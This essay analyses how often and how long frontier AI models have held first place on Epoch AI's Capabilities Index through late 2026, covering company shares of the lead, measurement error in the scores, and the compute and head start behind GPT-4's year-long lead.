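That is quite possible, since the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.57, nearly two points above GPT-4. If the November version was equally good, it would have led for 189 days, until GPT-4o came out, and Claude 3 Opus would never have been first. The long lead at the start of the sequence would then split into two, both much longer than any since. We can't tell from the published scores, and updates do not always improve a model's ECI, as GPT-4's June 2023 version shows.

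The first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 15 February 2024, also has no score. The May version scored 127.12, so an equally good February version would have overtaken GPT-4 two weeks before Claude 3 Opus did. Among later models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Deep Think are missing. Either could have cut another model's lead short if it had the top score at release. A missing model with a very high score could also have kept later models from leading, so the missing scores could have made the count too high or too low.

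### Have the leads become shorter?

Leads became much shorter in early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and Claude 3 Opus led for 40. Leads have not clearly shortened since. The median is 47.5 days for the first eight finished leads after GPT-4 and 49 days for the last seven.

The average lead fell from 58 days for the first eight to 45 for the last seven, because the three longest leads (84, 96 and 98 days) all began between June and December 2024. The result also depends on where one divides the sequence. Leads that began in 2024 have a median of 62 days, and those that began later have a median of 49. But the first three leads (40, 34 and 38 days) were shorter than most of the recent ones, which does not fit well with a steady decline.

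Comparing every lead with every later one avoids having to choose a dividing line. The 15 finished leads make 105 pairs. The later lead is shorter in 56 of them and longer in 49, close to the even split expected if the leads came in random order. Fifteen leads are too few to rule out a modest trend in either direction. The longest leads may have disappeared, since no lead that began after 2024 has lasted more than 61 days.

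The number of changes per year has been just as steady. First place changed six times in 2024, seven times in 2025 and three times in the first five and a half months of 2026, a pace of between six and seven a year.

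## Which companies have held the lead?

Only half of these changes moved first place from one company to another. In the rest, OpenAI replaced its own model. The Decoder's phrase "changed hands" can therefore give the false impression that companies overtook each other every few weeks.

Eight of the 16 lead changes in the July data were between companies, and OpenAI either gained or lost the lead in all eight. Anthropic took first place from OpenAI twice, and so did Google DeepMind. Each time, the next model to lead came from OpenAI.

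### Leads by company

Epoch AI reports leads only for individual models. Adding up the consecutive leads of each company's models in the July table gives these figures:

| Company | Lead began | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
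| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro | 133 by 23 April 2026, unfinished |

In the 784 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI led for 615 days (78%), Anthropic for 124, and Google for 45.

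GPT-4 stands out less in this table because its lead was only 1.6 times as long as the 216 days OpenAI led in 2025.

The counting rules that complicated the results for individual models hardly affect the company totals, because most of them only change how time is divided between two OpenAI models. Merging o3 with o3-pro doesn't change OpenAI's total, nor does dating o1 earlier or including the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had no score in July. In a later table, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives that version 125.98, just below GPT-4's 126.19. Starting Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on 31 March 2025 instead of 25 March would move six days from Google to OpenAI.

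The closest contest for the lead was on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's model was 0.3 points ahead on the July scores. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored higher, Anthropic would have led for 28 days and OpenAI's share would have been 75%.

OpenAI would still have led for 608 of the 784 days if the July table had left out its expensive Pro models. The only new interruption would have been a week in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 would have led until GPT-5.5 came out. Excluding the Pro models is a useful check because Google's Deep Think models, the nearest equivalents, have no score.

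### When OpenAI replaced its own models

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, 11 OpenAI models took and then lost the lead, eight of them to another OpenAI model. The seven-week median therefore depends heavily on how often OpenAI releases models. Even a company with no rivals would produce seven-week leads if it released a better model every seven weeks.

A different count shows how quickly rivals caught up. It ignores the leading company's own later models and runs until another company releases a model with a higher score. For the eight models that OpenAI replaced itself, the July scores give:

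| Model | Days in the lead | Days until a rival beat it | First rival to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 34 | 72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| o1-mini | 96 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| o3 | 55 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| o3-pro | 58 | 161 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | 70 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

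For the 15 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.4 Pro, the median time until a rival did better was 72 days, a little over ten weeks, which is longer than Epoch AI's seven-week figure. That is still far shorter than the 352 days GPT-4 went unbeaten, so rivals have been catching up faster since early 2024.

If OpenAI had not released o1 in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek would have taken first place from o1-mini with R1 on 20 January 2025. The 216-day figure for o3 depends on a tie, because xAI's Grok 4 has the same July score to two decimal places. If Grok 4 had scored slightly higher, the figure would be 84 days, but the overall median would still be 72.

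Competition may still have influenced OpenAI's releases, since a company that expects a strong model from a rival has a good reason to release its own sooner. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 alone would have ended GPT-5.2 Pro's lead on the July scores. The timing may have been a response to Anthropic or a coincidence, and we can't tell which from the release dates.

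### Companies that never led

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the only companies with a leading model in the July data. xAI, Meta and France's Mistral AI never led. Neither did any Chinese developer, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

xAI came closest. When it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the model was 0.94 points behind o3-pro on the July scores, and only 0.60 behind on the September ones. The following day's Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel, has no score in the July table. OpenAI's Pro models have scored between 0.5 and 2.7 points more than their standard versions. A similar gain could easily have put Grok 4 Heavy in front until GPT-5 came out four weeks later, so xAI may be missing from the list of leaders only because of a missing score.

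A lack of computing power doesn't seem to have held xAI back. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly seven and a half times its estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more.

Meta came closest in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1-405B was about one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the September scores. By August 2026, both xAI and Meta had fallen much further behind. xAI's Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points behind the leader and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 behind, and both scored lower than Moonshot's Kimi K3. No Chinese model came within 2.7 points of the leader on its release date.

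### June to December 2026

The list of leaders since June has to combine several sets of scores, because Epoch has refitted the index more than once and has not published a new list of leads. The table below uses the September scores for the summer. In those scores, Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Model | Company | Released | ECI, with the month of the score | Days in the lead |
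|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 (September) | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 (September) | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2 September 2026 | 164 (September) | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 166 (September), 169 (October) | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 (November) | unfinished or 8 |

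Two strong models came out over the summer without taking the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, scored 161.06, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.59. Both scored below Claude Fable 5 and slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. Whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro is counted as the leader in June, nothing overtook it until September.

The choice greatly affects the length of the leads, though, because the two models' scores are less than one point apart. If GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead of Fable 5, as it did on the July scores, it led for 132 days, the first lead of more than 100 days since GPT-4's. If Fable 5 overtook it, there were two leads of ordinary length instead.

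Claude Fable 5.1 had the shortest lead. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, dates that lead to 2 September. It reports that GPT-6 Astra launched early on 4 September in Beijing, when it was still 3 September in the United States. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model that day and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Counting GPT-6 Astra's release from general access would give Fable 5.1 a few more days in the lead.

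There is also a slim chance that Fable 5.1 never led. Lee gives a September score of 164 for Fable 5.1 but none for the original Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about a point between the two sets of scores. With the same gain, Fable 5 would have about 163.5, slightly less than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 was still ahead, its lead lasted 86 days and ended with GPT-6 Astra.

Several models came within a few points of Astra while it led the index. By 23 October, Epoch AI had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on 169, GPT-6.1 Sol on 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on 166. Google DeepMind had given Argon to partners on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. It was the closest Google had come to first place since February.

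Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 169, so it is unclear whether Opus 5.5 should count as a leader. In November, Epoch AI estimated a 72% chance that Astra was the more capable of the two and named Astra's 169 as the previous record. Crediting Astra with all 67 days is therefore reasonable, but far from certain to be right.

Claude Fable 5.2 broke the tie by scoring 174 points. Its five-point margin over Astra was the largest for a new leader since o1 in December 2024.

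It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 still leads. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 took the lead, and Hong lists both models at the top of the index without giving a score for either. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, Fable 5.2 led for only eight days. If not, Fable 5.2 had led for 26 days by 5 December. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but on a different index with its own tests.

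Frequent releases are not enough to take the lead. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. It came third on that same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

### Does the seven-week median still hold?

The table adds four finished leads, of 47, 85, 1 and 67 days, to the 15 from the July data. The median of all 19 is still 49 days.

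The median lead changes little if the doubtful cases are decided differently. Keeping GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5 gives a median of 52 days, and so does removing Fable 5.1 from the list of leaders. If GPT-6.2 Astra ended Fable 5.2's lead after eight days, the median is 48 days. Placing Opus 5.5 above the first Astra would split a 67-day lead in two and lower the median to between 44 and 48 days, depending on when Opus 5.5 came out.

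The split of time in the lead between companies has changed more than how often a new model takes the lead. From 9 June to 9 November 2026, Anthropic led for 86 days and OpenAI for 67. Anthropic also became the first company other than OpenAI to replace its own leading model, when Fable 5.1 took over from Fable 5. OpenAI's share of time in the lead since Claude 3 Opus came out has fallen from 78% to 74%.

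Most of this shift depends on Fable 5's narrow advantage over GPT-5.5 Pro. If GPT-5.5 Pro ranked above Fable 5 instead, Anthropic would have led for only one of those 153 days. Its stronger claim to first place begins with Fable 5.2 in November.

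## How many changes of leader exceed the measurement error?

Many of the changes of leader before Claude Fable 5 were also close. In its notes to Lee's analysis, Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the increases it counts are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. It expects counting only statistically significant changes to lengthen several leads "moderately".

How much the leads lengthen depends on the test. If a new leader must score at least one point more than the old one, 13 of the 16 changes remain. Only three remain if its uncertainty interval must lie entirely above the old leader's, but that test is far too strict. The best evidence is thin, but it suggests that the new leader was not actually better in about two of the 16 changes, and that measurement error hid at least as many real changes.

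### How close were the leaders?

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose by 35.5 points in 16 steps. The two largest steps, 6.6 points for o1-mini and 6.2 for o1, make up more than a third of the total. The median step was 1.6 points. Three steps were smaller than one point: GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.48, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus by 0.71, and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.94. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 1.04.

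The uncertainty intervals in the July table are much wider than these steps. For a typical leader, the interval runs from 2.7 points below the score to 6.7 points above it. GPT-5 Pro's interval, 147.41 to 157.34, is almost the same as GPT-5's. GPT-4 has the widest interval of any leader, 121.38 to 133.35, and the scores of the next four leaders fall inside it. In none of the 16 changes did the new leader's interval lie entirely above its predecessor's.

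A small gap on the index is also hard to see in benchmark results. Near a score of 50%, GPT-5.5 Pro's July lead of 0.29 points over Fable 5 corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and 0.6 on one as shallow as WeirdML (slope 0.08). On a 100-question test, the better model would answer at most one or two more questions correctly. By contrast, o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to about 33 percentage points at the steeper slope and 13 at the shallower one.

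Benchmark results vary by much more than 1.5 percentage points for other reasons. Epoch AI's current method starts from the assumption that scores on a typical benchmark scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%. With that much scatter, if every benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI and two models scored about 50% on each, they would need results on about 86 shared benchmarks to reduce the typical error in the gap between them to 0.29 points. The index has just over 50 benchmarks, and most models have results on only some of them.

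### What happens under stricter rules?

Epoch AI's July table has enough detail to repeat the count with a minimum margin, so that a new model takes the lead only if it beats the current leader's score by that margin. If it falls short, the old leader's score remains the one to beat, so several small improvements can still add up to a change of leader. With a one-point margin, for example, GPT-4 Turbo doesn't take the lead from Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o does five weeks later, beating Claude 3 Opus by 1.92 points.

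The table below applies several such rules to the July scores. The medians cover only finished leads after GPT-4's.

| A new leader must have | Changes of leader | GPT-4's lead (days) | Median later lead (days) | Longest later lead (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score (Lee's rule) | 16 | 352 | 49 | 98 |
| A margin of at least 1 point | 13 | 352 | 65 | 113 |
| A margin of at least 2 points | 10 | 426 | 96 | 122 |
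| A margin of at least 3 points | 8 | 464 | 84 | 174 |
| An interval entirely above the old leader's | 3 | 548 | 228 (only two leads) | 261 |

The one-point rule is a good match for Epoch AI's word "moderately". It removes three OpenAI models from the list (GPT-4 Turbo, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro) and raises the median lead from seven weeks to a little over nine. It also lengthens o3's lead to 113 days and GPT-5's to 103. It keeps all eight changes of leader between companies.

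The list of leaders depends heavily on the margin by which a new model must beat the previous leader, and any particular margin is difficult to justify. With a two-point margin, Anthropic never leads, because Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both improved on the previous leader by less than that. With a three-point margin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is back on the list, but Google never leads, because Gemini 3 Pro falls 0.05 points short. The median lead also drops from 96 days to 84 when the margin rises from two points to three, so a stricter rule doesn't guarantee longer typical leads.

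GPT-4's lead holds up much better. It is the longest under every rule, and most of the stricter rules make it longer. But it falls from 3.6 times as long as the next-longest lead under Lee's rule to 2.1 times under the strictest.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

If a model takes the lead only when its interval doesn't overlap the current leader's, three models take it: o1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-4 keeps the lead until September 2024, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by then scored four points more. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads for 261 days, through the releases of o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro still leads in June 2026, although GPT-5.5 Pro scores 6.6 points higher. That difference is about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a rule that excludes an improvement of that size is too strict to be useful.

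Part of the problem is that the overlap rule guards against an unlikely event, in which both scores are wrong by a large amount in opposite directions. Suppose that two models have 90% intervals of equal width and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. If the intervals only just fail to overlap, the probability that the higher-scoring model is better is 99%. For a probability of 95%, the gap between the scores would need to be only about 70% as large.

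The errors are also correlated, which makes the rule even stricter. If Epoch AI underestimates how hard a benchmark is, it underestimates all the models that did well on it. An error in the spacing of the scale also moves all the strongest models up or down together. Each model's interval includes these shared errors, but they largely cancel out in a comparison between two models.

In a made-up example, models A and B both have scores with a standard deviation of two points, and A is 1.5 points ahead. If their errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the probability that A is better is 70%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap's standard deviation falls to 0.9 points and the probability rises to 95%. Each model's own interval is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the intervals which case applies.

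Some errors affect only one model. A company may have tuned the model for particular tests, or the model may have results on only a few benchmarks that happen to suit it. These errors don't cancel out when two models are compared. Two models with results on the same benchmarks are therefore easier to compare than two with few benchmarks in common, even if all their intervals are equally wide.

### The probability that one model is better

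The more useful figure is the probability that the new leader is better than the old one. The July method couldn't give this, but Epoch AI's Bayesian version can. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison between models and better-justified uncertainty estimates as the Bayesian version's two advantages.

The probability that A is better than B is the share of the Bayesian method's draws in which A has the higher capability. If a draw makes a benchmark harder, it does so for both models, so shared errors need no separate correction.

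The choice of anchors affects the intervals but not these probabilities. GPT-5's interval now has no width, so a model could pass an overlap test more easily against GPT-5 than against a similar model that isn't an anchor.

Epoch AI has published two of these probabilities. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5; the two models tied in October. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower that month.

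If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99% chance that the higher-scoring model is better at a three-point gap implies that the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That chance would then be roughly 78% at a one-point gap and 95% at a gap of just over two points.

By that standard, six of the 16 changes of leader in the July data exceed the measurement error. They put o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in front. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on one pair of models with rounded scores. If the true gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 was two points, eight changes would pass, and if it was four points, only four would. Scores for older models may also have larger errors than those for Astra and Fable 5.1.

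The other changes are still more likely to be right than wrong. Even GPT-5 Pro, with the smallest margin, would have about a 65% chance of being better than GPT-5. One would also expect a version that thinks for longer to be slightly better, which is further evidence in its favour. The chances of error for all 16 changes add up to about two. So the new leader was probably not the better model in one or two cases, or perhaps three, but we can't tell which from the scores.

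### Changes that the count may have missed

Stricter rules can only remove changes of leader from the list, but measurement error can also cause real changes to be missed. A model that scored slightly below the leader may have been better. Eight models in the July table came within one point of the leader without overtaking it, excluding three cases in which OpenAI released a stronger model of its own on the same day.

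| Model | Released | Leader | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | o1 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 5 June 2025 | o3 | 0.93 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | o3-pro | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.78 |
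| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.29 |

By the same rough estimate of the error, two or three of these eight models were really ahead when they came out. That is about the number of false changes, so the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out. Sixteen is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many times the strongest scored model changed, although the list probably includes some models that never led.

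Six of the eight came from OpenAI's rivals while OpenAI was leading, so the July count of eight changes between companies could be too low and OpenAI's share of the time in first place too high. But during GPT-4's lead, no model with a July score came within one point of it before Claude 3 Opus.

These probabilities cover only part of the uncertainty. They are based on Epoch AI's selection of benchmarks, and a different selection could favour another company's models. They also depend on the new method, including its treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H criticised. Ordinary measurement error is very unlikely to explain a margin as large as Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra in November. A problem at the top of the scale would be a more plausible reason to doubt the size of that lead.

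### How Claude Fable 5 dropped off the list

When Fable 5 went one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had topped the index for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In the July scores that Lee used, Fable 5 was 0.29 points behind, so it is missing from the list of leaders. In the September scores it was ahead again, by 0.77 points.

None of these gaps is large enough to settle which model was better. By the rough estimate above, GPT-5.5 Pro has a 59% chance of being the better model based on the July scores, and Fable 5 has about a 72% chance based on the September scores. The leader is not the same in all three sets of scores, but the two models are very close in each.

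Refitting the index can reverse the order of two models even when neither has changed. Suppose models X and Y share a single benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and X scores five percentage points higher, with both near 50%. X is then about one ECI point ahead. If Epoch adds a second benchmark with the same slope, and Y scores eight percentage points higher on it, Y leads by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, or 0.29 ECI points.

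That example uses numbers close to the real ones, but the cause of the actual reversal is unclear. The seven benchmarks that Epoch announced on 8 July may already have been in the July fit. Corrections to FrontierMath are another possible cause. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch promised new results for Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models on the corrected version. According to ProPakistani, Fable 5's announced scores were 87% on the benchmark's first three tiers and 88% on the hardest tier, so FrontierMath had been strong evidence in its favour. New results for either model could easily have moved the gap by a point.

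ProPakistani also reported that Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 after a US government directive and was working to restore it. During the suspension, GPT-5.5 Pro was the highest-scoring model that customers could use, whichever of the two was better.

Lee's retrospective approach has the advantage of comparing all the models using the same evidence, and a later fit can correct a false impression from a new model's first few results. But the list doesn't show what people saw at the time. Anyone who looked at the index in mid-June would have found a leader that Lee's count leaves out. A history of which model appeared to lead on each date would need the scores from every past version of the index.

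Refits can move individual scores by more than the usual gap between leaders. GPT-5 nano, a small model, once scored 138.81 at its high setting and had 140.85 by July. GPT-5 mini went from 141.96 at its medium setting to 145.83, though part of that rise may be because Epoch AI later began giving all of a model's settings the same score. The switch to the Bayesian method in November moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

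Epoch AI says that such fluctuations rarely change the rankings much. This is probably right for the index as a whole, because one or two points matter little on a scale where the leading score has risen by 35 since GPT-4. Models whose scores move together also keep their order. The fluctuations are more likely to change which model is first, because the scores of the models competing for first place are often close.

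Between July and September, Fable 5 gained 1.06 points relative to GPT-5.5 Pro. A relative shift that large in the wrong direction would reverse four of the 16 changes, including the one that ended GPT-4's lead. If a refit put Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4 and left the other scores unchanged, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until 9 April 2024.

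## Why did GPT-4 lead for a year?

GPT-4 led for so long mainly because OpenAI trained it with several times more computing power than rivals used for the models they released in 2023. OpenAI had also finished training it about seven months before releasing it. Gaps in the data may also make the lead look longer than it was. One of the missing scores belongs to GPT-4's successor, so it is more certain that OpenAI led for 352 days than that GPT-4 did.

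### How large was the jump?

GPT-4 scored 125.82 in the July table. The scored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model from the previous generation, all came out after GPT-4 and scored between 112.64 and 118.00. The smallest gap, 7.8 points, is larger than any later gap between one leader and the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar jump on individual tests. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, about the same as the best language model from any other developer (70.7%). GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which cut the share of wrong answers by more than half. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 67%, GPT-3.5 solved 48%, and the best outside language model solved 26%. On six of the seven benchmarks in the comparison, GPT-4 also beat systems that researchers had tuned for that benchmark. Some of these results make GPT-4 look slightly better than it was.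 For example, OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, which probably helped it reach 92% on that test.

The Decoder was therefore right to call GPT-4 an outlier, but the size of the jump doesn't explain how long GPT-4 led. It could have scored four points lower and still led for the same 352 days, because no other model with a July score reached 122 before Claude 3 Opus. The closest rival was Claude Instant, a cheaper Anthropic model from August 2023, with 120.88. To explain the long lead, we need to know why other companies took until February 2024 to build a better model.

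### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, based on the hardware and the length of the run. That is about eight times its speculative estimate for an early GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI has never confirmed a figure for GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data from its report, citing competition and safety.

The table compares GPT-4 with some of the models that followed it. A dash means that Epoch AI gives no figure.

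| Model | Developer | Released | ECI (July) | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.82 | 21 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.36 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113.21 | 0.8 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | August 2023 | 120.88 | – |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 111.40 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 116.73 | – |
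| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | announced December 2023 | – | 50 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 120.85 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.86 | 16 |

Scale could plausibly explain the whole 6.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2. Claude 2 had less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, if Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude 2 is right. Ho and colleagues measured how capability rose with compute in three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. On average, each doubling of compute added the equivalent of 2.8 ECI points. At that rate, GPT-4's advantage of about 2.4 doublings should be worth 6.7 points. This is a rough check, and the close match is partly luck, because the three families taken separately give anything from 4.8 to 8.0 points.

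Scale alone was not enough, though. Falcon-180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, used about as much training compute as Claude 2 but scored eight points lower. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with about 18 times GPT-4's compute by Epoch's July estimate, but it scored five points less than o1, the leading model at the time. By then, training models to reason at length was a better way to achieve a high score than increasing scale alone. No company had yet released a reasoning model in 2023, so a big advantage in scale mattered more.

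Few companies could match that scale. Epoch AI searched for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4, and found 33. Only two of them came from OpenAI's rivals in 2023, Inflection-2 (from the start-up Inflection AI) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and both appeared near the end of the year. Epoch concentrated its search on seven developers that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. That list was too short, since it left out Anthropic, which made five of the 33 models. But it was drawn up for 2025, and in early 2023 xAI barely existed.

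A shortage of chips probably made the wait longer. Demand for Nvidia's AI processors exceeded supply in 2023, so a company that decided to catch up after seeing GPT-4 couldn't simply buy the hardware. It is hard to say how long this delayed any particular rival. The shortage doesn't explain Google's delay well, because Google designs its own AI chips and trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra with more than twice GPT-4's compute.

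The barrier is now much lower. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A company that wanted the same advantage over its rivals today would need a far larger run.

### The head start

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, according to the system card that OpenAI published with its report. OpenAI spent much of that time testing and adjusting the model.

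This makes a year-long lead less surprising. If Anthropic also needed seven months between the end of training and the release of Claude 3 Opus, it would have finished training by the end of July 2023, only four and a half months after GPT-4 came out. In that case, Anthropic must have planned the model, and perhaps begun training it, before it could learn much from GPT-4's release. Anthropic may well have moved faster than OpenAI, but a rival that started from nothing in March 2023 would have found it hard to overtake GPT-4 within a year.

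OpenAI may also have had better methods. A training run this large is too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI had built tools to forecast the result from much smaller runs. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it accurately forecast the model's final error at predicting text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals may have had similar tools, but a company without them would have taken a much bigger risk.

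Claude 3 Opus is a more direct comparison, because Epoch AI believes it was trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with compute held fixed, better methods raise capability by the equivalent of about seven ECI points a year, with a range of roughly two to twelve. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 but scored only one point higher. If both scores are right, Anthropic's methods in early 2024 were barely ahead of those OpenAI had used in 2022.

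There is a duller explanation, which is that GPT-4's score is too high.

### GPT-4's two scores

OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 4.1 points lower than the March version. Either the update made the model considerably worse at the tasks in these benchmarks, or much of the difference is noise. The update's uncertainty interval, 118.41 to 125.17, overlaps the original's, so noise is a reasonable guess.

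Anthropic's scores from 2023 look noisy too. Claude Instant, the cheap model, scored 1.5 points higher than Claude 2, the flagship. Claude 2.1, an update to Claude 2, scored 1.5 points lower than the original. Any one of these results could be real, but together they suggest that errors of a few points are common for models from 2023. The error in the gap between two 2026 models is about 1.3 points, which is probably too small for these older models.

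If the June score is more accurate, Claude 3 Opus was about five points better than GPT-4, not one. That would fit the usual pace of improvement much better, and OpenAI's methods would look less exceptional.

The length of the lead is less sensitive to this error, and only Claude Instant could plausibly have shortened it much. If Claude Instant was really the better model, GPT-4's lead ended after 148 days. But Claude Instant scored 4.9 points lower, and even if the error in such a gap were typically four points, GPT-4 would still have close to a 90% chance of being ahead. Mistral Large scored almost the same as Claude Instant, but it came out three days before Claude 3 Opus, so it could have shortened the lead by only three days.

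### The missing scores

Several models that might have ended GPT-4's lead sooner have no score in the July table. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model is most likely missing because Epoch is still trying to collect enough benchmark results for it, so a missing score is not a sign that the model is weak.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo matters most because its September score is only 0.21 points below GPT-4's, so the chance that it was actually better is a little under one half.

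Epoch AI estimated the compute behind GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by calculating how much would normally produce their benchmark scores, so the estimates also roughly rank the models by performance. The estimate is 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.6 × 10²⁵ for each of the other two, which would put GPT-4 Turbo slightly ahead. This is weak evidence, because such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and Epoch doesn't specify which version of GPT-4 Turbo it used.

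If GPT-4 Turbo had been better than GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would have lasted only 237 days, but OpenAI would still have held the lead for the remaining 115 days.

Including Google's missing models could also have shortened OpenAI's lead. If the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was as good as the May version, the lead ended after 338 days. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is also missing from the July table. With 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, it could well have been better than GPT-4, but other large models have disappointed. Google announced the Gemini 1.0 family on 6 December 2023, 267 days after GPT-4's release, but didn't make Ultra available to customers until the following February.

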